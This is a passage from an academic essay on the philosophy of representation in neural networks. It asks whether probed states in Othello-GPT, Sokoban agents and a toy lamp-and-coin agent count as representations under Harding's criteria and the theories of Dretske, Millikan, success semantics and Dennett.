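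Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither inference is safe. Jiang tested networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply a string of brackets is nested, removed the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. This can happen, for example, if an activation stores a fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the original probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second. The network's performance collapses if its later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second, but the activation still contains the fact in both cases.

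A better test deletes one direction after another until no linear probe does better than guessing, then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their relative accuracy in this test, compared with less than 3 per cent for random directions. Some states that had seemed unused mattered a great deal. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so a nonlinear copy of the state could remain.

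Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, removed a single direction from language models at every decision in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the models switched between actions more often. By Jiang's argument, this shows that the models' play depends on that direction, but not that they need the information it carries.

The same caution applies to edits that fail, such as most edits to the Sokoban agent's state for which box it will move next. Researchers may have edited one copy of this information while the network read another, so we can conclude only that nobody has shown that the network uses the information.

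### When an edit succeeds for the wrong reason

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. They note that any network that compresses its data well will have states that correlate with things in the world, so a sceptic can deny that this one is about the bridge. But when researchers held this state at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model exploits the state. The experiment shows that the state can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence about normal operation, when the state stays far below that value.

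Researchers can avoid extreme values by swapping in part of the activation from another input. But swaps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model with an added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. They then take a direction halfway between this neuron's direction and the one that makes the next verb singular or plural. Swapping activations along this combined direction makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number.

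We can do the same to the lamp-and-coin agent. Let *s* be +1 when S is active and −1 when it is inactive, and suppose the agent goes left whenever *s* is positive. Now add a number *c* that records the colour of the wall, +3 for red and −3 for blue, and connects to nothing. Take two episodes with the lamp on the right, one with a blue wall and one with a red wall. Their activations (*c*, *s*) are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). If we replace the first activation's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the second's, both numbers rise by 3:

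(−3, −1) → (0, 2)

The agent now goes left, as though the red wall had sent it there. Changing *c* by itself would have done nothing.

Sutter and colleagues found directions of this kind in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their method searches for a direction whose swaps produce a desired output, so it can easily find one that combines unrelated states. An Othello probe is trained without regard to the network's output, so its direction is less likely to be such a mixture. A mixture would also be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves on a thousand different boards.

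### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, brings these checks together. On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

1. *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use.* The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

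The test for information is a probe that succeeds on examples it was not trained on.

To test for use, researchers make the activation less informative about the property and check whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that we don't know how the later layers decode the information. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for them, limited to kinds that the later layers could plausibly resemble, such as small linear ones. If *H* measures how uncertain a probe *g* is about its answer, the edited activation *x*′ must satisfy

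*H*(*g*(*x*′)) > *H*(*g*(*x*)) for every plausible and successful probe *g*

Probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before. In practice, researchers can train only a sample of the plausible probes and check only some of the other properties.

The output must also get worse in the expected way. If a language model is continuing "the man with the children", removing information about singular and plural should make it give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the edit had disturbed something else. For Othello, removing the network's information about C3 should affect the moves whose legality depends on C3 and leave the others alone.

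To test for misrepresentation, researchers start from a case that the system gets wrong, edit the activation so that the probes give the true answer, and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that representation to "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

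### Which theory asks for what

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks that defenders of several theories of content could use, including Millikan's and Neander's, rather than as a theory of content in itself.

Dretske's 1981 account supplies a stricter form of the information criterion, since he requires certainty where Harding requires a successful probe. It also uses learning to allow for error. His 1988 theory adds control over behaviour, so it requires all three criteria.

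Millikan emphasises use and error. Information usually plays some role during training, since S would not have come to control the agent's choice if the lamp had not been a guide to the coin. After training, the correlation could disappear without changing what S means.

Success semantics doesn't require a state to carry information, even at the start. Suppose someone builds an agent that wants a coin, and gives it a state that switches on at random and makes the agent go left. The action succeeds if the coin is on the left, so the state means *the coin is on the left*, even though a probe of that state would predict the coin's position no better than chance. On this theory, a probe can therefore miss a state that has content, and it can also detect a state that has none.

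Dennett would not say the random agent has a belief about the coin, because assuming that it knows where the coin is would not help predict its choices. He requires something like all three criteria, since he thinks beliefs should mostly be true, guide action and allow for mistakes. But he applies them to the whole system before he applies them to any state inside it.

Dretske's later theory requires a single state to meet all three conditions, and Dennett's comes close to requiring this of the system as a whole. Every theory except Dretske's early one requires use.

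### Which systems pass

| System and fact | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT: who holds each square | Yes | Yes | After an edit |
| MetaOthello networks: the board, and which game it is | Yes | Yes | After an edit |
| Sokoban agents: coming box pushes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Sokoban agents: the agent's own coming moves | Yes | In some levels | Not shown |
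| Sokoban agents: which box will move next | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| IRIS: position of the ball | Yes | Weak evidence | Not shown |
| DIAMOND: position of the ball | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| AlphaZero on Hex: patterns such as bridges | Yes | By the program, but not traced to a state | Not tested |
| Poker transformer: chance of winning | Some | Not tested | Not tested |

If representation requires only that error be possible, the probed states of Othello-GPT and the MetaOthello networks count as representations. After an edit, the network's state is wrong about the board, and the network chooses moves that fit that state.

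The Sokoban agents don't pass this test as easily, because the probed facts concern their own future. If researchers edit a state so that it indicates a push to the right, and the agent then pushes the box right, the edit has made the state true. If the agent doesn't push the box right, the state is false, but the edit gives no evidence that the agent uses it. To show that the agent uses a false state, we would have to give the state a different content, such as *an open route leads right*.

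### Mistakes that nobody planted

The errors in Othello-GPT are also unusual because the experimenters caused them. They show that the network would act on a wrong board state if it had one, but not that it ever has one in normal play.

For the lamp-and-coin agent, a natural error would be going left and finding nothing. If we switch S off in such an episode, the agent finds the coin, so S passes Harding's test for misrepresenting the coin. S is never wrong about the lamp unless we intervene, so there is no natural error about the lamp to correct.

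For a real network, researchers would need to find positions where it makes a bad move on its own and the decoded board is also wrong. They would then check that the move suits the decoded board and that correcting the board corrects the move. The original studies of Othello-GPT and the Sokoban agents don't seem to include this comparison, and clear published examples are hard to find for any game-playing network.

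Two recent papers come close to providing the evidence we need. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) trains probes on Othello-GPT to detect whether a move is illegal and which rule it breaks. But the experimenters put the illegal moves into the game records, so the mistakes are not the network's own. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) decodes the board from networks trained on chess games and measures how much it differs from the true board. We also need to know whether the network's illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board.

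The experiment looks feasible. In 10,000 positions, the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games would provide about 517 illegal moves to study, and the version trained on random games about one.

Researchers would have to avoid attributing the probe's mistakes to the network. Even with the best linear probe, about 23 per cent of decoded boards may contain at least one wrong square, yet the top move of the network trained on random games is almost never illegal. Many of the wrong squares presumably don't affect the top move, and in other cases the error may lie in the probe rather than the network. An illegal move will also sometimes be legal on a wrongly decoded board by chance, so researchers should compare the results with those for boards with randomly changed squares.

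Even a clear result would leave open whether a state can be called mistaken. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judges whether two things are the same. One unequal pair puts it into the state that it normally enters for equal pairs, and it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents the pair as equal, but we could also describe it with a slightly different algorithm that treats this pair as a special case, and then the state was never wrong. This is the disjunction problem again. To call the state mistaken, we have to prefer a description that fits the network less exactly, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct such mistakes. On Millikan's theory, the state is mistaken instead because its consumers did their job in the past only when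 the two things were equal.

### If the map can be as complicated as we like

Interventions raise a further difficulty when researchers use them to show that a network follows a whole algorithm, such as "work out the board, then find the legal moves". In a framework called causal abstraction, they translate an activation into new coordinates with a reversible function φ, the alignment map. They replace the values of some coordinates with those from another input, translate back, and run the rest of the network. If the output always matches what the algorithm would produce after the corresponding change, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

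Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is trivial if φ can be any reversible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes for any network that performs the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible output can result from some activation. They also assume that the possible inputs are countable and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Since each activation then identifies its input, φ can itself compute the output the algorithm requires and translate it back into an activation that produces that output.

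If Othello-GPT were a perfect predictor, for example, it would implement an algorithm that never uses the state of the board. This algorithm could number every possible game in alphabetical order and look up the legal moves under the current game's number.

The experiments support this to a surprising degree. In one, Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps between language models of several sizes and a simple algorithm for completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The maps matched the algorithm perfectly on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They could also align the algorithm with two small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

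The obvious reply is to take the map's complexity into account. As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient, and the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance. In another experiment, the map failed on sentences containing names that weren't used to train it. This suggests that it had memorised its examples, and we can learn little about the network from such a map.

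Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements all these algorithms in the minimal sense, but deny that each one explains its behaviour. A good explanation should be compact and should predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. Freeborn (2026) makes a similar demand in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, drawing on Dennett's account of real patterns. A network understands something only if its internal model captures real regularities and has a stable connection to the thing it models.

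The Othello results do well by this standard. A linear probe for the whole board uses the same 98,304 numbers (192 directions of 512 numbers each) for every position, whereas a map that looked up games one by one would have to grow with the number of games. The earlier, nonlinear Othello probes were more open to this worry.

Counting a map's complexity isn't enough to separate representation from correlation. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity, and even a linear map can mislead, as the wall-colour example shows. Theories of content that require use add another restriction, since they also consider what the network's own later layers respond to. If only a researcher's elaborate map can pick out a state, training probably didn't shape the later layers to use it.

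### A fact that is readable but unused

The number *c* in the lamp-and-coin agent is the clearest case of information that the network carries without using. A probe can read the wall's colour from *c* perfectly, but *c* affects nothing. On Dretske's 1981 definition, *c* carries the information that the wall is red. On his later theory, it doesn't represent the colour, because learning never gave it control over anything. On Millikan's theory, *c* has no content because it has no consumer. It has no content on success semantics either, because it causes no actions. Dennett's view gives us no reason to credit the agent with beliefs about the wall, because doing so wouldn't improve our predictions.

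The theories disagree about a state that has lost its use. Suppose that, after training, someone cuts the connection from S to the choice of door. The agent now chooses at random, but S still correlates with the lamp.

| Theory | Does *c* represent the wall's colour? | Does S still represent something once disconnected? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1988) | No | Presumably yes, because it keeps the function it acquired in learning |
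| Millikan | No | Yes, much as a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping |
| Success semantics | No | No, because it no longer leads to any action |
| Dennett | No | No, because attributing a belief no longer helps to predict what the agent does |

A state may also be unused only for now. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls makes no difference to its search, but could become useful if the rat wanted a good place to climb out. On Whyte's version of success semantics, content depends on the actions a state would cause given any desire, so a state that tracked the texture could have content before the rat wanted to climb. On Dretske's later theory, the state would have content only once learning had put it to use.

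The Sokoban state for the next box might never have affected the agent's moves, might have affected them only early in training, or might still affect them through a copy that the edits missed. Researchers could test for a missed copy by removing every linear trace of the fact and comparing the damage with the damage from removing random directions. To find out whether the agent once used the state, they would need to repeat the test on checkpoints saved during training.

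## What exactly does a probed state represent?

A state can pass the tests for information, use and error and still fit several descriptions of its content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reads the first Othello probes as evidence that the network models the board through propositions such as *there is a black tile on e4*. The same evidence also fits *the tile on e4 is mine* and *the moves so far leave a black tile on e4*.

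Chalmers divides the principles for assigning content to a state into two groups. Information principles assign content by what the state correlates with upstream, and seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use principles assign content by what the state does downstream. They work better for abstract concepts but often leave several contents possible, so theorists increasingly combine the two.

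### Black or mine?

A disc's colour is the product *m* × *t*, where *m* gives its owner (+1 for mine, −1 for theirs) and *t* gives the player to move (+1 for black, −1 for white). Suppose *m* and *t* are independent and each takes its two values equally often. Half of my discs are then black, so *m* alone carries no information about colour. The state that a linear probe reads as "mine" therefore can't mean *black* by itself. A more complicated state could, but it would have to cover both "mine" with black to move and "theirs" with white to move. A nonlinear probe can combine these cases, and Nanda and colleagues report that one identified colours with up to 98.7 per cent accuracy.

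Nobody has found a part of the network that treats the two cases alike, and it is hard to see why there should be one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's, and that the network has to predict moves for each player in turn. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, alternate in the same way, drawing at each step either on the moves of the player about to move or on those of the opponent.

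On Dretske's 1981 definition, the network carries information about both colour and ownership. His later theory and Millikan's favour ownership, because the later layers use ownership rather than colour. Success semantics also favours ownership, because the legality of the predicted moves depends on it. Dennett's view does too, because the legal moves stay the same when all the colours and the player to move are swapped.

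Some of the edits support this reading too. A successful edit with a black/white probe fits either content, because changing a disc from black to white in a given position also changes its owner. The linear edits are more informative. If the test positions include both players' turns, the same "mine" direction had to work as *black* on black's turns and as *white* on white's.

Even "mine" is ambiguous. Nanda and colleagues assigned the labels by whether the move number was odd or even, but a player with no legal move has to pass, and the network's vocabulary has no symbol for a pass. Suppose black moves and white has to pass, so it is black's turn again. The move count still implies that it is white's turn. If the network's state follows the move count, it will classify a black disc as "theirs". That is false if "theirs" means *belongs to the opponent of the player about to move*, but true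 if it means *belongs to the opponent of the player whose turn the move count implies*. The explanation in terms of legal moves favours the first content. Researchers could collect positions that follow a pass and check both the state and the predicted moves.

### Is the format evidence about content?

Each later layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation, so it can easily use anything that a linear probe can read. This gives us some reason to prefer the linearly readable content, but only a weak one, because a nonlinear layer can also compute a product such as *m* × *t*.

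A network also doesn't necessarily use information that is stored in a convenient format. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* describes a one-layer network whose top move was legal about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the board from the network's activations, but editing the encoded board did not change the network's predictions as expected. This is not very surprising, since only the output step comes after that layer. In the eight-layer network, edits at the last two layers had little effect, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there.

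So the format matters only to theories of content that take into account what uses the state. For Millikan and the later Dretske, the format helps show what the network's later layers could respond to. It matters less for success semantics and Dennett, because two networks could store the board differently and still make the same moves.

The format might also be evidence of how a content is put together. The probe that Lee and colleagues built uses separate vectors for squares and labels. The main difference among its label vectors is between "empty" and "occupied", and the next is between "mine" and "theirs". A version that replaces the square vectors with separate vectors for rows and columns is nearly as accurate. This raises the question of whether the state means *C3 is mine* or *the disc in column C and row 3 is mine*.

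The two propositions are true in the same positions. If a proposition is just a set of possible situations, a view Chalmers mentions, they are the same content. They differ only if a proposition also has parts, such as a concept of a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar pair, "triangular" and "trilateral". One response is that these are two ways of representing a single property, so the difference lies in the vehicle, not in what it refers to.

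### How far out does the content lie?

When you see a chair across a room, your visual state correlates with the chair, the light coming from it and the activity in your retinas. The distance problem is to explain why the state is about the chair and not about the light or the retinal activity. It seems to be about the chair, because you may walk over and sit on it. Landau and Keren raise the same problem for networks and argue that correlations can't solve it, since every link in the causal chain correlates with the state.

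The program that generated Othello-GPT's training games used each move it chose both to update its record of the board and to extend a list of moves. The network received only the list. But under fixed rules the list determines the board, so in ordinary games a state can't be right about one and wrong about the other.

Dretske's strict definition doesn't determine which link the state represents, because both are equally certain. In 1986 he proposed that a state is about a distant thing if the creature can learn new ways of detecting that thing. The network that Chawla and colleagues trained on ordinary Othello and Iago doesn't meet this condition, although it learned two sets of names for the same squares. When they gave it ordinary games and applied one fixed rotation to its activations, it predicted the matching Iago moves almost perfectly, unless they did this at the last layer. Without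 the rotation it scored −2.9, on a scale where uniform guessing scores 0. These results mean that the network has two board states with the same structure, one for each set of names, while Dretske's proposal requires a single state that either set could activate.

For Millikan and success semantics, a state represents the condition that makes the resulting action succeed. In one of Papineau's examples, someone wants food and goes to the fridge. The belief they act on is that there is food in the fridge, because that has to be true for the trip to satisfy their desire.

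According to the encyclopedia, Millikan's version may not exclude the nearer links. A frog can't catch food unless light from the food reaches its eyes, so the light may also help explain its success. Millikan could reply that the light explains how the frog's state arose, while the food explains why snapping benefited the frog. Likewise, the list of moves explains why Othello-GPT has a certain activation, and the board explains why the moves it then predicts are legal.

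Neander requires that what a state represents be a cause of that state. This counts against the probed state representing the present board, although earlier boards did limit which moves could come next. Dennett doesn't think there has to be a single right answer about what the state represents. Papineau takes a similar view of creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires.

One of Chawla and colleagues' other networks learned both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, two games in which the same list of moves can produce different boards. When a long list of moves is legal in both games, it almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, and the network's activations encode the ordinary board. If such a list did come from DelFlank, the network would receive the same input and compute the same activations, which would then encode the wrong board for the game in progress.

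Some of the network's states are false here if they are about the board, but all of them are true if they are about the list. The case parallels the lamp-and-coin agent's one bad episode in forty, with the list in place of the lamp and the board in place of the coin. The error would also be a natural one, since no experimenter has edited anything. On Millikan's theory and on success semantics, the states that don't match the board are false, because DelFlank's rules and board now determine which moves are legal.

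### Fact, forecast or instruction?

Williams and colleagues distinguish a proposition from a system's attitude towards it. For example, believing that a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire. Chalmers adds that probing suits belief-like states, and that it isn't obvious how to extend it to goals.

The Sokoban agent's path channels raise this problem directly. A high value at a square in a rightward box channel can't simply mean *a box is here*, because the planned path also covers squares that no box has reached. Three other readings remain:

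| Situation | *An open route leads right* | *A box will go right from here* | "Push the box right from here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes the box right, but the route is blocked further on | False | True | Carried out |
| The route is open, but the agent leaves the box alone | True | False | Not carried out |

The forecast is true exactly when the agent carries out the instruction, so we can't tell them apart by checking what happens to the box. But if the box doesn't go right, the agent should correct a forecast and still try to carry out an instruction. Researchers could secretly fix a box in place and see whether the state fades after a failed push or persists while the agent tries again.

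The existing evidence counts against reading the probed state as a simple instruction. Taufeeque and colleagues found that, in hard levels, edits to the box directions seemed to work only when the new push would not obviously get the box stuck. An agent that just obeyed the state would also have made the pushes that obviously got the box stuck. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually worked out a better one.

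The evidence also counts against interpreting the probed state as a simple forecast. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network forming plans in levels from which they had removed the player. With no player to push the boxes, any forecast of a push would be false, although statements about open routes could still be true. Because these examples were selected, we can't infer from them how often this happens.

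Even the factual reading has several versions. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent keeps using one target for two boxes, pushing one off to make room for the other. If a state means that a push leads to a target, it could be true every time, but if it means that the push is part of a solution, it is false.

The theories divide much as they did over the lamp and the coin. Dretske's later theory favours the open route as what the state represents, while Millikan's allows the state to describe and direct at once. To apply success semantics, it would help to train an agent that sometimes has to get boxes onto targets and sometimes keep them off. A description of routes would be useful for both goals, but an instruction to push would have to change with the goal. Dennett could credit the agent as a whole with a belief about the route and an intention to use it, without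 assigning either to the channel.

In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the weights connecting the network's path channels encode how each action changes a position. This is closer to a plain fact, since it would be useful whatever the agent was trying to do. On Chalmers's account, a network's weights would encode attitudes that are usually inactive, such as standing beliefs, and its activations would encode the currently active ones.

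### The verdicts on the lamp-and-coin agent

The state S is active when the lamp is on the left, and it makes the agent go left. The theories interpret it as follows:

| Theory | What S means | When S is false |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, strict definition | The lamp is on the left | Only if something activates S while the lamp is on the right |
| Dretske, with a looser definition of indication | The coin is on the left | Lamp left, coin right |
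| Dretske's 1986 view | Indeterminate | No definite answer |
| Millikan | The coin is on the left; go left | Lamp left, coin right |
| Neander, if the program places the lamp first | The lamp is on the left | Only if something activates S while the lamp is on the right |
| Neander, if the program places the coin first | The coin is on the left | Lamp left, coin right |
| Success semantics, if the agent wants the coin | The coin is on the left | Lamp left, coin right |
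| Dennett, with frozen weights | At best, the lamp is on the left | Only if something activates S while the lamp is on the right |
| Dennett, if training continues | The coin is on the left | Lamp left, coin right |

Lamp left and coin right occur together in 2.5 per cent of episodes. In the other 97.5 per cent, S is not false under any theory that gives a definite answer, so collecting more episodes of the same kind would do little to help us choose between the theories.

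### Breaking the training correlation

The obvious experiment is to freeze the weights and separate the lamp from the coin by randomising the lamp's position. The agent will still follow the lamp and will find the coin half the time. S is now false in 25 per cent of all episodes on the *coin* reading, and never false on the *lamp* reading. But, as with the kimu, we can't tell from behaviour alone which reading is right.

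The experiment does count against theories that base content on present correlations. Suppose the lamp now appears over the wrong door 95 per cent of the time. S has become a good sign that the coin is on the *right*, so such a theory would reverse S's meaning even though nothing in the agent has changed. Dretske gives a similar example. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels will ring them, and a ringing bell will no longer indicate that someone is at the door. Chalmers notes that teleological theories avoid this problem by relying on correlations from evolution or learning.

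To learn more, we need an agent with more than one source of evidence. A Sokoban agent has a memory, so it can learn from a failed push as well as from what it sees. Researchers could block a box's route to a target with a wall that doesn't appear in the agent's observation, so that the route still looks open.

At first, the path state should be active on any reading. If it persists after a push has failed, while the picture still shows no wall, it probably tracks the picture. If it fades and the agent tries another route, the state is responding to evidence about the route itself. That result would favour the content *an open route leads right* on Dretske's 1986 view, since the agent can detect a blocked route in more than one way. It would also give Dennett reason to credit the agent with a belief about the route, because no rule about the picture alone would predict the change.

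A negative result would be harder to interpret because invisible walls never occurred in training, so the agent had no chance to learn what a failed push means. Researchers could include a few invisible walls in training and save other layouts for the test. On Millikan's theory, the content would probably be the same whatever the result, because it depends on why pushes succeeded in the past.

### Can a state be about a board that exists only in a program?

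So far we have assumed that there is a board for Othello-GPT to be right or wrong about. For the version trained on random games, nobody placed physical discs, and the board was a record in the memory of the program that generated the games.

Many researchers see no difficulty in saying what a probed state represents. Li and colleagues write that in Othello the "world" is the current board position. Chawla and colleagues call an internal representation a world model if it is enough to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. That process can be a program. Beckmann and Queloz use a story about a crow that hears people calling out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. The players then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches their game. The natural conclusion is that the crow has been keeping track of the board.

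There is a good argument that a simulated board is real enough to be represented. The program that generated the training games used its record of the board to work out which moves were legal, so that record helped to cause the lists of moves from which the network learned. People also have true and false beliefs about bank balances, and about chess games played aloud without a board.

One objection is that the players in the crow example have a real board on the table, while Othello-GPT's connection with its board depends on a convention. Freeborn's links between the network and the game include a rule that assigns each move symbol to a square. The network has no access to that rule, and its states would fit any other set of 64 things related in the same way. Perhaps the network only sorts lists of moves by what can follow them, and people find it convenient to draw the results as boards.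 If someone types in a new list by hand, there may be no record of a board anywhere.

This last point isn't decisive, because a child can think about Santa Claus although he doesn't exist. On a historical theory, it may be enough that boards existed when the state acquired its content. The mixed-rules networks also count somewhat against the idea that the network only sorts lists. The same list can come from two games with different boards and different legal moves, so the list alone doesn't determine which moves are legal.

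The objection about squares is stronger. It suggests that the state is about an entry in the program's record, which programmers happen to call C3, rather than a disc or a place. But that entry is outside the network, and the state can be wrong about it. If the entry doesn't count because it is only part of a program, the lamp-and-coin agent has the same problem whenever its doors are simulated. S could then be about only the numbers in the agent's input, not the coin or the lamp.

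## Does training reward give internal states a function?

On Dretske's later theory and on Millikan's, S has content because training gave it a function. If adjusting a network's weights can't give a state a function, neither theory assigns S any content. Both philosophers mostly had animals in mind, whose inner states get their functions from natural selection or the animals' own learning.

### Learning from feedback

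Millikan gives hearts the function of pumping blood because pumping explains why hearts still exist. In 1973 Larry Wright had proposed a broader rule, roughly that anything that exists because of its effects has a function. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a leaking gas hose in a laboratory. The leak persists because the gas knocks out any scientist who tries to mend it, but knocking out scientists isn't its function. Garson (2012) points out in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* that such cases are easy to find. Obesity can sustain itself by discouraging exercise, but discouraging exercise isn't its function.

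Nicholas Shea responds by naming particular processes that create functions instead of looking for one general rule. According to Butlin, Shea's list includes natural selection and learning from feedback, each of which can "stabilise" a feature because of what the feature does. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection and unlike a gas leak, it builds complex systems that can reach the same outcome in varied conditions, often by using representations.

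Butlin extends this to machines. A process can create functions if an entity receives inputs from its environment, produces outputs that affect that environment, and gets feedback that determines which of its features persist. The lamp-and-coin agent's training fits this description. It kept the link from S to the left door because going left when S was active usually found the coin, so finding the coin is the link's function. Othello-GPT's states can acquire functions too, since the feedback need not be a reward.

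### Goals for whole systems

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, can also give a whole system a goal. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the system's output doesn't affect the next input. A reinforcement learner's outputs affect its next inputs, so it has to learn which actions lead to reward later.

An algorithm called Q-learning shows how this works. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow action *a* in situation *s*, and after each step it moves the estimate in the direction of

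*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *a*′ is the best action in the new situation *s*′, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a box needs two pushes to reach a target, only the last push earns a point, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects the whole error. After one success, the estimate for the last push rises from 0 to 1. Next time, the estimate for the first push rises to 0.9. The agent will now make the first push because it leads to the rewarded one.

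Butlin holds that an output is an action only if it results from learning or reasoning that takes into account how outputs affect later inputs, and that only systems that perform actions have goals. On this view, the Sokoban agents have goals, while Othello-GPT has parts with functions but no goals.

On Butlin's account, the lamp-and-coin agent has no goal. Butlin excludes systems that merely learn which of several options yields the most reward, because their choices don't affect later situations, and this agent's episode ends after one door. So the link from S to the left door has the function of finding the coin, but the agent isn't pursuing the coin. Butlin's account therefore can't supply the desire that success semantics requires for this agent.

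The account avoids the problem that frozen networks posed for Whyte's reinforcement clause. A frozen Sokoban agent keeps its goals on this account because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

### A copy trained by imitation

Butlin considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner. The copy behaves exactly like the original, and we could even explain its outputs by the rewards they lead to, since those rewards explain why the original produced them. Butlin still denies that the copy is an agent, because the consequences of its outputs played no part in its own training. Its only connection with reward is that its training data came from a system trained on reward.

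The same issue about content arises if we record the trained lamp-and-coin agent's choices and train a second network to reproduce them from the lamp's position. This network develops a state S\* that does just what S does. But its feedback depended on matching the recorded choices, which always followed the lamp, so the coin made no difference to the feedback. On Millikan's theory, S\* therefore means something like *the lamp is on the left*. When the lamp is on the left and the coin is on the right, S is false and S\* is true, even though both networks open the same door.

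AlphaZero falls between the two cases. Its network resembles a copy because it learns by imitating a search, but the search uses the network's own forecasts, and the program's moves determine the positions and results the network learns from next. On Butlin's account, the goal of winning plausibly belongs to the whole program, not the network alone.

### Does selection need copying?

Training a network does not normally copy its connections, so Millikan's original definition gives them no function directly. Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) weakens the requirement by defining a trait's function as whatever it did that led to its being copied *or retained* in preference to others in a population. Garson argues that retention explains everything we want functions to explain, because it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, accounts for why the trait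 is there, and allows for a trait that can no longer perform its function.

Garson's main example comes from the brain. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. If both eyes are covered, the neurons remain responsive to both, so disuse alone doesn't explain the loss. Connections from the open eye must be displacing those from the covered eye. The surviving connections don't reproduce, but they persist because they carry visual information, and Garson concludes that carrying it is their function.

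One might worry that hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones. Garson replies that scattered rocks aren't a population, because the survival of one has no effect on the survival of another. Rocks in a pile do grind against each other, so he adds a measure of how widely the members interact:

linkage = pairs that affect each other / all possible pairs

In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. Among connections competing for a single muscle fibre, the linkage is close to 1. Garson leaves open whether a group must reach a threshold, such as 0.5, to count as a population, or whether being a population is a matter of degree.

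The lamp-and-coin agent scores well on this measure. When S is active, the agent may go left or right, and the two probabilities add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. If we treat these two dispositions as the population, the linkage is 1.

It is less clear that individual connections compete. Garson denies that a connection gets a new function just by growing stronger when one neuron often activates another, since nothing has lost out to it. In gradient descent, however, connections that contribute to the same forecast can interfere with each other. Suppose a network forecasts a reward by adding two weights, the reward is always 1, and each update changes both weights by the same fraction of the remaining error. If the weights start at 0.8 and 0, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. The larger weight leaves little error for the smaller one to correct, so the connections compete to some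 extent, although neither disappears.

Someone who thinks functions require copying can still allow that trained states have functions of a kind. Garson explains that, on Millikan's theory, a mechanism with a function can give "derived" functions to the things it produces. People built training programs to increase reward or reduce error, so the states these programs produce could have the derived function of helping to do so. Their functions would then depend partly on the purposes of the people who wrote the programs.

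### The mathematics of selection

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models trained by reinforcement learning. Let *s* be an output's score for some trait and *T* the average score over everything the model might produce. Let ω be the probability of an output after an update divided by its probability before. Then

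Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E(ω Δ*s*)

The covariance term is positive when outputs with high scores become more probable. The other term covers changes in the score of the same output, which can occur when the trait is an internal state that the update has altered.

Under some learning rules, the change in probability takes a particularly simple form. Suppose an agent chooses among several fixed policies, using policy *i* in a share *w*ᵢ of episodes and earning an average reward of *r*ᵢ with it. The replicator equation, a standard model of evolution, is

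d*w*ᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*)

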